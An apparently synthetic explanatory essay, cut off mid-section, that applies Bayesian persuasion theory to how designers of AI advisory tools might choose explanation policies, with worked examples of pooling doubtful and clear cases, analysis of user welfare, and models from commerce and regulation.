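# AI explanations designed to win acceptance by making doubtful and clear cases look alike

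## The prosecutor, the judge and the AI adviser

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a diagnostic model might suggest a biopsy to a doctor, or a shopping site might recommend a product to a customer. Such systems often explain their recommendations with a confidence score, a list of the factors that counted most, or a few sentences of reasons. Whoever decides how much these explanations reveal may care more about getting the user to accept the recommendation than about helping the user decide well.

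Economists study such situations under the name Bayesian persuasion. One party controls what another gets to learn, and can often steer the second party even when the second is fully rational and knows what the first is doing. For AI advice, the theory implies that a designer who profits from acceptance does best by giving doubtful cases the same explanation as clear ones, up to the point where a rational user would stop accepting. The designer can do this without putting a false statement in any individual explanation.

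### A trial with numbers

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with a courtroom example. A prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any evidence, both put the probability of guilt at 0.3.

If the judge comes to believe that the defendant is guilty with probability μ, convicting is worth μ to her and acquitting is worth 1 − μ. So she convicts when μ is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow let her break the tie the prosecutor's way. Not much hangs on this, since evidence a hair stronger would settle it.)

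The prosecutor's only lever is the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, and the law then obliges him to report the full outcome. With no investigation at all, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the judge's belief after an incriminating result:

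P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

In a hundred trials, the investigation produces incriminating results for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is therefore 50 percent likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. After the other result, she knows that the defendant is innocent, because no guilty defendant produces it.

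Putting other numbers in place of 3/7 shows why the prosecutor stops where he does.

| Chance that an innocent defendant looks guilty | Share of incriminating results | Probability of guilt after one | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 30% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.68 | 44% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.46 | 0% |
| 1 (no information) | 100% | 0.30 | 0% |

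As the investigation becomes less careful, convictions rise and then fall sharply. The judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so there must be at least one guilty defendant for each innocent one convicted. With 30 guilty defendants, the judge will convict at most 30 innocent ones.

The judge rightly convicts 30 defendants, rightly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everybody. The investigation has raised the prosecutor's convictions from none to 60 without making the judge's decisions any more accurate. She can't improve on this by refusing to convict on an incriminating result, because she would then be acquitting everybody and would still be right in only 70 cases.

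### The terms, and the averaging rule

In persuasion theory, the prosecutor is called the sender and the judge is called the receiver. The state is whatever the receiver is uncertain about, here guilt or innocence. The judge's belief before she sees the evidence is the prior, and her belief afterward is the posterior.

In this literature, a "signal" is the whole investigation, a rule that fixes how likely each result is in each state. In ordinary speech the word means a single message. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves. The sender picks the signal, and the receiver sees which one he picked. Chance then settles the state and the result, and the receiver sees the result and acts. Commitment means that the sender cannot swap the rule for another, or hide the result, once he sees how things have turned out.

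A rational receiver puts only one restriction on the sender: the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. In the trial, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. If the judge expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have reason to hold the higher belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors averaging to the prior, some investigation produces exactly those posteriors.

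The averaging rule proves that the prosecutor can get at most 60 percent of defendants convicted. Let C be the share of defendants whom the judge convicts. The judge convicts only when the posterior is at least 0.5, and no posterior is below zero, so the average posterior is at least 0.5 × C. That average must equal the prior of 0.3, so C is at most 0.6. For any prior below 0.5, the maximum is twice the prior, so a prior of 0.1 allows 20 percent. If the prior is 0.5 or higher, the judge convicts without any investigation, and the prosecutor gains nothing from one.

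The prosecutor exploits the jump in the judge's behaviour at 0.5. Evidence of innocence does him no harm, because the judge was going to acquit anyway, while evidence of guilt wins a conviction once it raises her belief to 0.5. Without the jump, his advantage can disappear. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) consider a receiver who picks a number as close as she can to the unknown state, and a sender who wants the number to be high. Her choice changes in proportion to her belief, and the sender cannot change that belief on average, so he is indifferent between revealing everything and revealing nothing. An AI adviser is in the prosecutor's position if the user must take or leave its recommendation, but may not be if the user blends its forecast smoothly into her own estimate.

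### From the courtroom to AI advice

In AI advice, the sender is the designer, who chooses how the system explains its recommendations, and the receiver is the user, who accepts or rejects those recommendations. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) already treats the maker of a predictor as a sender, a principal who supplies predictions to an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's.

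| In the courtroom | In AI advice |
|---|---|
| Conviction | Acceptance of the recommendation |
| The evidence there is to uncover | Case quality: the probability, available to the system, that its recommendation is right in this case |
| The investigation | The explanation policy: the rule for which explanation goes with which kind of case |
| The reported result | The explanation on the screen |
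| The 0.5 at which the judge convicts | The acceptance threshold: the lowest probability of being right at which the user gains by accepting |

The threshold depends on the user's stakes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not doing one is worth ε, a value between 0 and 1. If the system recommends a biopsy, the physician gains by agreeing when the probability of disease is at least ε. When a needless biopsy does little harm compared with a missed disease, ε is low, so even a fairly doubtful recommendation is worth following.

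The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the analogy needs a designer who likewise wants acceptance whether or not the recommendation is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that, by the same mathematics, a designer who completely shared the user's aims would disclose everything. A seller who earns a commission on each accepted recommendation might value acceptance for its own sake, and so might a vendor whose customers renew only if their staff follow the tool. An organisation that bought the system to make its decisions uniform may count every override as a failure. The sender's objective in the model can also be social welfare, as when a public body tries to raise acceptance because it is convinced that people reject good advice too often.

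*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes persuasion as an explicit design goal in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests things like products and films. Its own experiment uses explanations to move people towards greener options. The user studies reviewed in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) measure whether participants agree with a recommendation separately from whether they choose correctly. Together, the two papers show that a designer could aim for agreement without aiming for correct choices, though neither shows that any particular company puts agreement first.

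### In what sense an explanation is a signal

An investigation produces evidence about guilt, but it is less obvious that a highlighted word or a list of reasons is evidence of anything. Guo and colleagues make the connection by treating explanations as information for a decision. They define the decision by the available actions, the possible states, the payoff for each combination of the two, and the prior. The value of anything the person sees before acting is how much it would raise an ideal Bayesian agent's expected payoff above what the agent would get by choosing on the prior alone. In their worked biopsy example, which uses hospital records and chest X-rays with ε set at 0.5, all the patient's data together was worth about 0.12, adding roughly a quarter to the agent's expected payoff without it. The explanations they generated were worth substantially less on their own.

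In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes two ways an explanation can inform a user. The direct way is to state the probability that the prediction is correct. A user who sees "90 percent" and has grounds to trust the figure can take it as her posterior. The indirect way is to show which features of the case drove the prediction, so that she can compare the model's use of them with her own understanding. If a loan officer sees that a model relied heavily on an income figure she knows is out of date, she learns something about the chance that the model is right.

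Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features of a case and the model's prediction cannot help an ideal agent who already has both. Statisticians call such an explanation a garbling, a processed version of information she already holds in full. Actual people can still benefit from it, because they cannot extract everything the features contain. The result also implies that a designer's explanation policy can sway a user only to the extent that she lacks the underlying data or cannot work out the quality of the case from them.

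Real users also depart from the ideal in ways that are harder to explain. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps of the words behind the model's prediction raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over no explanation. Heatmaps of random words raised it by about 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Any benefit from the random heatmaps can hardly have come from showing people the model's reasons.

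The indirect route is further complicated because the choice of what to show is itself informative. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) distinguish a sophisticated user, who asks why the algorithm picked these features and left out others, from a naive one, who takes the displayed features at face value and fills in the rest with her usual best guess. The judge is sophisticated, since she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and discounts its results accordingly. Guo and Spiess assume that designer and user want the same thing, but they note that a designer with other aims could deceive the user by leaving out what matters most, even if every displayed value is accurate.

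### Where the match is loose

The prosecutor's ideal investigation can establish guilt beyond doubt, but an AI system can at best produce a probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow address the same concern about real prosecutors by redefining the state as the most informative result the sender could obtain. For AI advice, the state is then case quality, and full disclosure means telling the user that a recommendation has, say, a 62 percent chance of being right. Cases fall along a scale of quality instead of dividing into guilty and innocent. The system's probabilities also have to be accurate, because otherwise they mislead the designer as well as the user.

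A trial concerns one defendant, but a single explanation policy covers thousands of cases, so Kamenica's example of a school that grades its students for the job market fits better. Unlike in the courtroom example, the school may know every student's ability before it chooses a grading policy. The analysis still holds if there are many students, employers know the overall spread of ability, and the grading policy is public. Probabilities then become shares, so instead of one innocent defendant having a 3/7 chance of looking guilty, 3/7 of the weak cases get the strong explanation. The designer doesn't need to pick those cases at random. Some detail unrelated to quality can decide which doubtful cases get the confident wording, just as a school can let attendance slightly affect grades.

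The analogy is weakest on honest reporting. The prosecutor must hand over whatever he finds; Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that withholding material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. The designer of an AI system has no general duty of this kind. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a provider whose interests oppose those of the person receiving the explanation can choose the explanation algorithm, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for some methods, the reference data used for comparison. These choices leave enough ambiguity, on the paper's argument, that the provider can produce explanations nobody can contest, even without tuning them against a particular method.

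Commitment matters because users have no reason to trust a strong explanation if the designer can attach it to any case he likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe in their working paper that a sender who cannot avoid knowing the truth may still be able to commit in advance to a coarse rule for disclosing it, as in the school example. An explanation policy written into software might serve as such a rule. Where the designer cannot commit, the courtroom result is still useful as an upper limit on his gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much as he could in any other communication game with the same receiver.

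## Theory: the explanation policy that wins the most acceptances

How much a committed designer can gain depends on the mix of cases his tool handles. Suppose the tool's recommendations fall into three tiers of quality, and the user accepts a recommendation only if she thinks the probability that it is right is at least 0.75, because accepting a wrong one loses her three times as much as accepting a right one gains her.

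| Tier | Share of cases | Chance of being right | Distance from the threshold | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40% | 0.95 | +0.20 | +0.080 |
| Borderline | 30% | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.045 |
| Poor | 30% | 0.20 | −0.55 | −0.165 |

The user knows these shares and probabilities, but she can't tell which tier a case belongs to unless the explanation reveals it. If the tool gives no explanation, or the same one every time, each recommendation has a 0.62 chance of being right (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2). That is below 0.75, so she accepts nothing. If the explanation always reveals the tier, she accepts the clear cases and turns down the rest, so 40 percent of recommendations are accepted.

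### Spending the slack

Under full disclosure, the user accepts clear cases, which have a quality of 0.95, though she would accept any case of at least 0.75. The surplus is 0.20 per clear case, or 0.08 averaged over all cases, since 40 percent are clear. The designer can use this slack to get doubtful cases accepted by giving them the same explanation as the clear ones. A user who sees that explanation can judge only the pool as a whole, and she accepts as long as its average quality is at least 0.75, a requirement called the obedience constraint.

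Each borderline case falls short of the threshold by 0.15, so including all of them uses up 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 of the slack and leaves 0.035. Each poor case falls short by 0.55, so the remaining slack is enough for 0.035 / 0.55, or 6.4 percent of all cases, which is about a fifth of the poor tier. Acceptance reaches 40 + 30 + 6.4 = 76.4 percent. In a thousand cases, about 764 get the strong explanation, and about 573 of those recommendations (75 percent) are right. The other 236 cases, all poor, get a weak explanation, and the user refuses them.

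Other policies do worse:

| Cases that get the strong explanation | Average quality of the pool | Acceptance | Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only (full disclosure) | 0.95 | 40% | 20 |
| Clear, plus as many poor as the slack allows | 0.75 | 54.5% | 136 |
| Clear and borderline | 0.80 | 70% | 140 |
| Clear, borderline and about a fifth of the poor | 0.75 | 76.4% | 191 |
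| Clear, borderline and a third of the poor | 0.725 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 0.62 | 0% | 0 |

Acceptance collapses when the designer uses more slack than he has, just as the judge stops convicting when the investigation becomes too careless. The second row has the same average quality as the optimum but 22 points less acceptance, because the designer has used his slack on poor cases, each of which uses up more than three times as much as a borderline one.

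### The general rule, and a proof

The rule is to give the strong explanation to cases in descending order of quality until the obedience constraint binds, which happens when the average quality of the cases receiving it has fallen exactly to the threshold. In the last tier included, only some of the cases may receive it.

A policy with a dozen explanations can't beat the best policy with two. Suppose the user accepts after seeing explanation A, and also after seeing explanation B. If the designer replaces both with a single explanation, the average quality of the cases that receive it lies between the two old averages, so it is still at or above her threshold and she still accepts. Explanations that she refuses can be merged in the same way. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) shows that when the user's choice depends only on her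 belief and her own preferences, this simplification works exactly when any mixture of two beliefs that lead to the same action also leads to that action. When her choice also depends on the whole spread of explanations on offer, as it may for an inattentive user, the merging itself must not change her choice. The designer can still vary the wording as much as he likes, provided that the variations don't help the user tell better cases from worse.

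With two explanations, a policy is just a decision about what fraction a(q) of the cases of each quality q gets the strong one. If f(q) is the share of all cases that have quality q, and t is the acceptance threshold, the designer's problem is

maximise Σ f(q) a(q), subject to Σ f(q) a(q) (q − t) ≥ 0.

The first sum is acceptance, and the second is the slack left over.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a policy admits poor cases amounting to at least 1 percent of the total and refuses at least as many borderline ones. Replacing poor cases amounting to 1 percent of the total with borderline ones leaves acceptance unchanged but raises slack by 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.004, enough to admit further poor cases amounting to 0.7 percent of the total. The original policy was therefore not the best. The same kind of swap improves any policy that admits lower-quality cases while refusing higher-quality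 ones, so the best policy must admit cases in order of quality, highest first. It must also use up its slack unless it already admits every case, because otherwise the designer could admit a few more. Only one level of acceptance satisfies both conditions, and for the three tiers it is 76.4 percent.

The argument doesn't require three tiers. Kamenica's review includes an example in which the state is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sender gets a payoff only if the receiver's estimate reaches a cutoff. If case quality were spread that way and the cutoff were 0.75, full disclosure would win acceptance for the best quarter of cases. Pooling would win acceptance for the best half, because the average quality between 0.5 and 1 is 0.75.

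Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity and may cut items into pieces. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the knapsack method for a receiver who either adopts or rejects and a sender who cares only about adoption. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) gives the version in which some acceptances are worth more to the sender than others. The best policy then takes doubtful cases in descending order of the sender's gain divided by the receiver's loss.

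For example, suppose the designer earns 1 on each accepted recommendation, but 4 if it is a poor one, perhaps because the poor ones promote an overpriced product. A borderline case then earns 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 per unit of slack, and a poor one earns 4 / 0.55 = 7.3. The designer now does best to use all his slack on poor cases and exclude every borderline one. Acceptance falls to 54.5 percent, but his earnings per case rise from 0.95 to 0.98. So admitting cases in order of quality is best only when all acceptances pay about the same.

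### The same result as a picture

The designer's payoff from each case depends on the average quality of the pool the case is in. The payoff is 0 if that average is below 0.75 and 1 otherwise, so a graph of payoff against average quality is a single step. The lowest concave curve that never dips below this graph is called the concavification of the payoff. (A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it.) In the example, quality runs from 0.2 to 0.95, and the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a quality of 0.2 to 1 at 0.75, then stays flat.

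The height of the curve at the overall average of 0.62 is

(0.62 − 0.2) / (0.75 − 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.55 = 0.764,

which is the acceptance rate that the slack argument gave. No policy can do better. By the averaging rule, the pools' qualities must average 0.62 overall, and no pool pays more than the height of the sloping line at its own average. The average payoff therefore can't exceed the line's height at 0.62. The two ends of the sloping part also show what the best policy looks like, with one pool at exactly 0.75 and another at 0.2.

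The picture can mislead when there are more than two tiers. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the curve over the receiver's full beliefs, where its height always equals the sender's best payoff, but they warn that a curve drawn over averages gives only an upper limit. In the example, the designer reaches that limit because his refused pile contains only poor cases and so averages 0.2. If the threshold were 0.9, the curve's height would be 0.6, but the slack would be only 0.02. That is enough to admit borderline cases amounting to 6.7 percent of the total, so acceptance would stop at 46.7 percent. Most borderline cases would have to be refused, which would raise the refused pile's average to 0.375, so the designer couldn't split his cases the way the picture suggests. The slack rule gives the right answer at both thresholds.

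The method predates the theory of persuasion. Kamenica writes that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had hired a group of economists to study disarmament. One worry was that American negotiators might reveal facts about the US arsenal by how they bargained.

### When silence or full disclosure is best

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does best to reveal nothing if his payoff is concave (curving downward) in the receiver's beliefs, and everything if it is convex (curving upward). A step-shaped payoff is neither, so the best policy for the three tiers reveals some information but not all.

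A designer does best by giving no explanation when users would accept every recommendation anyway, just as the prosecutor needs no investigation when the judge would already convict. For instance, a user with a threshold of 0.6 would accept every recommendation at the average of 0.62. A user with a lower threshold therefore learns less from the designer, even though her preferences are closer to his. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that closer agreement between sender and receiver can reduce communication. Giving no explanation can also be best when the user has no threshold, for instance if she relies on the tool in proportion to its expected quality and the designer's revenue rises with her reliance at a diminishing rate.

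Full disclosure becomes attractive when the designer pays for mistakes. Suppose he earns 1 per acceptance and loses L whenever an accepted recommendation is wrong. A poor case is wrong 80 percent of the time, so it brings him 1 − 0.8L on average, and he stops trying to get poor cases accepted once L exceeds 1.25. Borderline cases become unprofitable when L exceeds 2.5, and he then has nothing to gain by hiding anything. His average payoff from an accepted case becomes exactly proportional to the user's only at L = 4. So, at least with this mix of cases, a liability of 2.5 times his fee is enough for full disclosure, even though he doesn't fully share the user's aims at that level.

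*On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (2026) gives a condition under which full disclosure is optimal that is weaker than earlier ones, so it covers more situations. The condition applies directly to the two parties' payoffs, so it can be checked without first working out how the receiver will respond to each belief.

### What the user gets out of it

Let accepting a recommendation be worth its quality minus the threshold, and refusing it be worth zero. Under full disclosure, the user gains 0.20 on each clear case and nothing on the others, for an average of 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 per case. Under the designer's best policy, clear cases still add 0.08 to her average, but borderline cases subtract 0.045 and poor ones subtract 0.035, so her average gain is zero, the same as with no advice.

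The user gains nothing because the designer has used up all the slack, which would be her gain under full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove two general results behind this. At an optimum, a receiver who does what the sender wants is typically indifferent between doing it and not, and a receiver who takes the sender's least preferred action is certain that it's the right one for her. The user of the three-tier tool never rejects a recommendation that she would have accepted with full information. She errs only by accepting too much, and she accepts 191 wrong recommendations per thousand cases instead of 20.

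Improving the tool may not help the user. Suppose the developers raise the accuracy of clear cases from 0.95 to 0.99. With full disclosure, her gain would rise to 0.096. A designer who maximises acceptance instead uses the improvement to get more poor cases accepted, so acceptance rises to 79.3 percent and her gain stays at zero. She also accepts more wrong recommendations, 198 per thousand instead of 191, because she accepts more recommendations overall and a quarter of them are still wrong.

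The receiver could do better if she could commit to a rule. A hospital could tell its supplier that it will ignore the tool unless strong explanations prove right at least 80 percent of the time. The supplier would then pool clear cases with borderline ones and leave out all the poor ones, and the hospital would gain 0.035 per case. If the hospital required 95 percent, it would gain the full 0.08. But the supplier may doubt the threat, because a pool that is right 75 percent of the time is still worth accepting once the tool is in place. Kamenica mentions research in which the receiver gains some power to commit because she can lower her own payoff from certain actions in advance.

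The designer's choice of policy depends largely on how he makes his money. A rational user would pay up to 0.08 per case for the tool with full disclosure and nothing for the tool with the acceptance-maximising policy. A designer who earned money only by selling advice to such users would therefore disclose everything. Pooling is profitable when the designer earns revenue from each acceptance, or when the person who buys the tool isn't the one harmed by its mistakes.

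### Is it deception?

The user's belief about the pool is correct. When she sees the strong explanation, she thinks the recommendation has a 75 percent chance of being right, and it is right 75 percent of the time. Kamenica points out that this holds for Bayesian receivers in general. Across all the cases in which a receiver gives something a certain probability, it should be true that often. A designer can also display accurate confidence scores and still pool, which needs separate treatment. The user also knows the policy, and she is no worse off than if the tool had never existed. If deceiving someone means causing her to believe something false, it is hard to say which of her beliefs is false.

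The policy is still open to complaint. In a poor case, the system has information that its recommendation is probably wrong, but the designer has it show the user the same explanation she would see if the recommendation were almost certainly right. If he told her, she would refuse. Her belief is accurate on average, but that is little comfort to a patient whose biopsy was one of the poor cases. The complaint, however, is about withheld information, and the user knows the designer is withholding it. She can work out how many of the strong explanations belong to poor cases, but she can't tell which ones.

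The description depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is about the wording of the explanation. "The system recommends a biopsy because of the patient's age and the outline of the lesion" could be true in all three tiers, but "The evidence in this case is very strong" is false in the poor tier, however good the pooled cases are on average.

The other assumption is that the user knows the policy. Suppose she has only read about the tool's performance on clear cases and believes that a strong explanation always means 0.95. The designer then faces no obedience constraint. He can attach the strong explanation to every case, and she will accept them all, at an average quality of 0.62. Her average result is 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13, which is worse than having no tool. This is deception in the ordinary sense, and it can harm her more than the pooling in the theory, which can take away the benefit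 of the advice but can't push an informed user's average result below zero, because she would stop accepting.

### Two models from commerce

Sellers faced the same choice long before AI systems did. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) models a sender who draws "prospects" at random. Prospects vary in how profitable they are to the sender and how relevant they are to the receiver, who sees only a signal and accepts if the expected relevance exceeds his opportunity cost. The sender typically profits most from partial disclosure, in which he pools very relevant prospects that earn him little ("baits") with less relevant ones that earn him more ("switches").

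The clear cases in the three-tier tool also work as baits, but its designer pools for a different reason. He earns the same from every acceptance, and he pools because he knows the exact threshold at which the user starts to accept. Rayo and Segal's sender doesn't know the receiver's opportunity cost. Suppose it's equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that the chance of acceptance equals the expected relevance. Half the prospects have a relevance of 0.9 and earn the sender 1 if accepted, and the other half have a relevance of 0.3 and earn him 3. If he reveals which is which, he makes (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) / 2 = 0.9 per prospect. If he pools them, the expected relevance is 0.6 and the average profit from an acceptance is 2, so he makes 1.2. If both kinds were equally profitable, pooling would gain him nothing. If the more relevant prospects were also the more profitable ones, he would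 make 1.5 by revealing everything and 1.2 by pooling.

The receiver loses less than in the three-tier example. His average gain drops by only one fifth, from 0.225 to 0.18, because a receiver with a low opportunity cost still benefits from accepting a pooled prospect. A designer who can't target one exact threshold leaves users some of the benefit, and the amount depends on how their thresholds vary.

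Peitz and Sobolev, in *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), add prices. A monopoly firm sells a product to two kinds of customer. Flexible customers all value it equally. The product is equally likely to be a good or a bad match for each picky customer, and only the firm can tell which. The firm recommends the product to every picky customer with a good match and may also recommend it to a fraction of those with a bad match. Customers know that fraction.

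A numerical example shows how closely the model follows the slack rule. Peitz and Sobolev's charts use a value of 110 for a good match, 30 for a bad match and a production cost of 75. Suppose flexible customers value the product at 90, so the firm must charge no more than that to sell to them. At a price of 90, a picky customer gains 20 from a good match and loses 60 from a bad one. The firm can therefore recommend the product to one bad match for every three good ones before picky customers stop following the recommendation. At that ratio, 75 percent of the picky customers who get a recommendation are good matches, and picky customers gain nothing on average. The firm earns 15 on each sale to a bad match, but society loses 45, because the product costs 75 to make and is worth only 30 to the buyer.

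Peitz and Sobolev write that recommending the product to such a customer can be considered "false advertising", even though everyone in their model knows the policy and updates correctly. They note that these customers later regret the purchase. This description is harsher than the accuracy of the average belief would suggest, because it is based on what happens to the person who got the bad match.

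If all customers are picky, the firm doesn't inflate its recommendations. It can charge what a recommended product is worth to them on average, so it bears the whole loss from a bad match and stops recommending bad matches. Inflation is profitable only when one price has to suit both picky and flexible customers. The firm can instead sell to them separately, charging picky customers 110 through the channel that gives recommendations and sending flexible ones to a direct channel, where the inconvenience leaves them 10 worse off. With the numbers above, the firm inflates its recommendations if fewer than 57 percent of customers are picky, and sells to the two groups separately otherwise.

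A regulator might ban recommendations of bad matches. Peitz and Sobolev examine such a ban for an online marketplace that makes the recommendations, takes a share of the seller's profit and lets the seller set prices. With the same numbers, the ban produces the best possible outcome if fewer than about 34 percent of customers are picky. Everyone buys through the convenient channel, nobody gets a bad match, and picky customers with a good match pay 90 for something worth 110 to them.

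When between 34 and 57 percent of customers are picky, the ban lowers total surplus, the combined gain of customers and firms. The marketplace can no longer gain from the extra sales, so it takes all the profit on picky customers at a price of 110, and the seller moves flexible customers to the direct channel. If 45 percent of customers are picky, avoiding bad matches adds about 3.4 per customer to the surplus, but the inconvenience of the direct channel subtracts 5.5. The surplus therefore falls from 12.75 to about 10.6 per customer. Above 57 percent the ban changes nothing, because the marketplace wouldn't inflate its recommendations anyway.

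The ban "backfires" when it lowers total surplus, but customers never do worse under it. In the example at 45 percent, they gain nothing with or without the ban, the seller's profit stays the same, and the marketplace bears the entire loss. A regulator who cares only about customers would have no reason to avoid the ban. If the marketplace and the seller are one firm, the range where the ban backfires narrows to between 50 and 57 percent.

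Other rules have mixed results in the model. A regulator who could make the recommendation policy depend on the seller's prices would achieve the best outcome for any mix of customers, but would need to know a lot about costs and tastes. A cap on the marketplace's share of the profit makes inflation more common, because it cuts what the marketplace earns from separating customers but not what it earns from inflation. Adding the cap to the ban can only raise total surplus, though for some mixes of customers the two together still do worse than no regulation.

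The ban does harm because of the second sales channel, and AI advice may have no equivalent. If a diagnostic tool has no inferior version to push people towards, requiring full disclosure lowers acceptance in the three-tier example from 76.4 percent to 40 percent and gives the user back her 0.08. The case for caution about such a rule is stronger where the supplier can respond by changing what he sells, for instance by keeping the informative explanations for an expensive version and giving everyone else a cruder tool.

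## Theory: mixed users and restricted explanations

The designer of the three-tier tool had two advantages that few real designers have. Every user had the same acceptance threshold, 0.75, so he knew how far he could let the quality of his pool fall, and he could attach the strong explanation to any case he liked. In practice, doctors with different patients will have different thresholds, and many explanations must consist of true facts about the case or follow a rule that someone can write down and check.

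### Strict and lenient users

Suppose all the tool's users see the same explanations, but some are strict and accept a recommendation only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right, while the rest also accept one that is 75 percent likely to be right. Strict users refuse every recommendation in the pool, where the chance of being right is 75 percent, so the designer must decide whether they are worth winning over.

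To win them over, he has to raise the average quality of the pool to 0.9. By the earlier calculation for that threshold, he can then include all the clear cases but only a few borderline ones, and both kinds of user accept 46.7 percent of recommendations.

There is also a compromise with two levels of strong explanation. The higher level goes to half of the clear cases and a few borderline ones, which average 0.9, and everyone accepts them. The lower level goes to the remaining clear and borderline cases, which average 0.75, and only lenient users accept those. (With a single threshold, two explanations were always enough. Here, merging the two levels would change what strict users do.)

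| Share of strict users | Best policy | Lenient users accept | Strict users accept | Lenient users' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21.4% | One pool at 0.75 | 76.4% | 0% | 0 |
| 21.4% to 50% | One pool at 0.9 and one at 0.75 | 70% | 23.3% | 0.035 |
| Over 50% | One pool at 0.9 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 0.07 |

Switching from the compromise to the single pool at 0.9 raises strict users' acceptance by 23.3 points and lowers lenient users' acceptance by the same amount. The designer therefore switches once strict users are more than half of all users.

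Lenient users benefit when strict users are the majority. They then gain 0.07 per case, close to the 0.08 they would get from full disclosure, and accept 47 wrong recommendations per thousand cases instead of 191. Strict users gain nothing under any of the three policies, because the best pool they are offered is exactly at their threshold.

### Asking users how strict they are

If the designer could tell the two groups apart, he would show each its own pool. If the groups were the same size, average acceptance would then be 61.5 percent instead of 46.7 percent. He could not sort users by offering a settings menu with a "cautious" mode, with the pool at 0.9, and a "relaxed" mode, with the pool at 0.75. A lenient user gains 0.07 per case in cautious mode and nothing in relaxed mode, so everyone would choose cautious mode.

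In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2016), Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues prove that no such menu can help. In their model, the receiver gains the state minus a private threshold if he acts and zero if he doesn't, and the threshold is unrelated to the state. The sender may ask for the threshold and tailor what she reveals to the answer. For every menu that leads receivers to report their thresholds honestly, a single policy, applied to everyone, gives each receiver the same expected gain as the menu and leads him to act just as often. The proof uses the receiver's expected gain as a function of his threshold. Under any menu, this function is convex and lies between the receiver's expected gains under no disclosure and full disclosure. A single policy can produce any function with those properties.

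Kolotilin and colleagues show that the result fails when the user has more than two possible actions, so it doesn't cover a doctor who can accept, refuse or order a further test. It also assumes that the sender has to ask users for their thresholds. A sender who already knows a user's threshold can tailor explanations to it freely, and a system that logs which recommendations each user has accepted could come close to knowing it.

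Thresholds in a real population are probably spread out rather than limited to two values. Kolotilin and colleagues find that if the density of thresholds is log-concave, like the bell curve and many other single-peaked curves, the sender (here, the designer) does best to reveal every state below some cutoff and pool all those above it. Below the peak, thresholds become more common as quality rises, so raising the stated quality wins over more users than lowering it by the same amount loses, and the designer benefits from telling cases apart. Above the peak the reverse holds, and he benefits from pooling.

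A spread of thresholds can remove most of the designer's gain. In the earlier example, case quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone's threshold is 0.75, pooling raises acceptance from 25 to 50 percent. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, acceptance under full disclosure is still 25 percent, but the best possible policy raises it to only 26.7 percent. One such policy states the true quality of every case up to 0.8 and pools the rest. Users with thresholds below 0.8 lose nothing, since they would have accepted every pooled case under full disclosure.

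The cutoff rises and the sender reveals more if she cares more about the receiver's welfare or if receivers become more reluctant to act. Reluctant receivers have the same effect that strict users had on the three-tier tool. They accept a pool only if its average is higher, so the designer leaves out its worst cases.

### Users with their own evidence about the case

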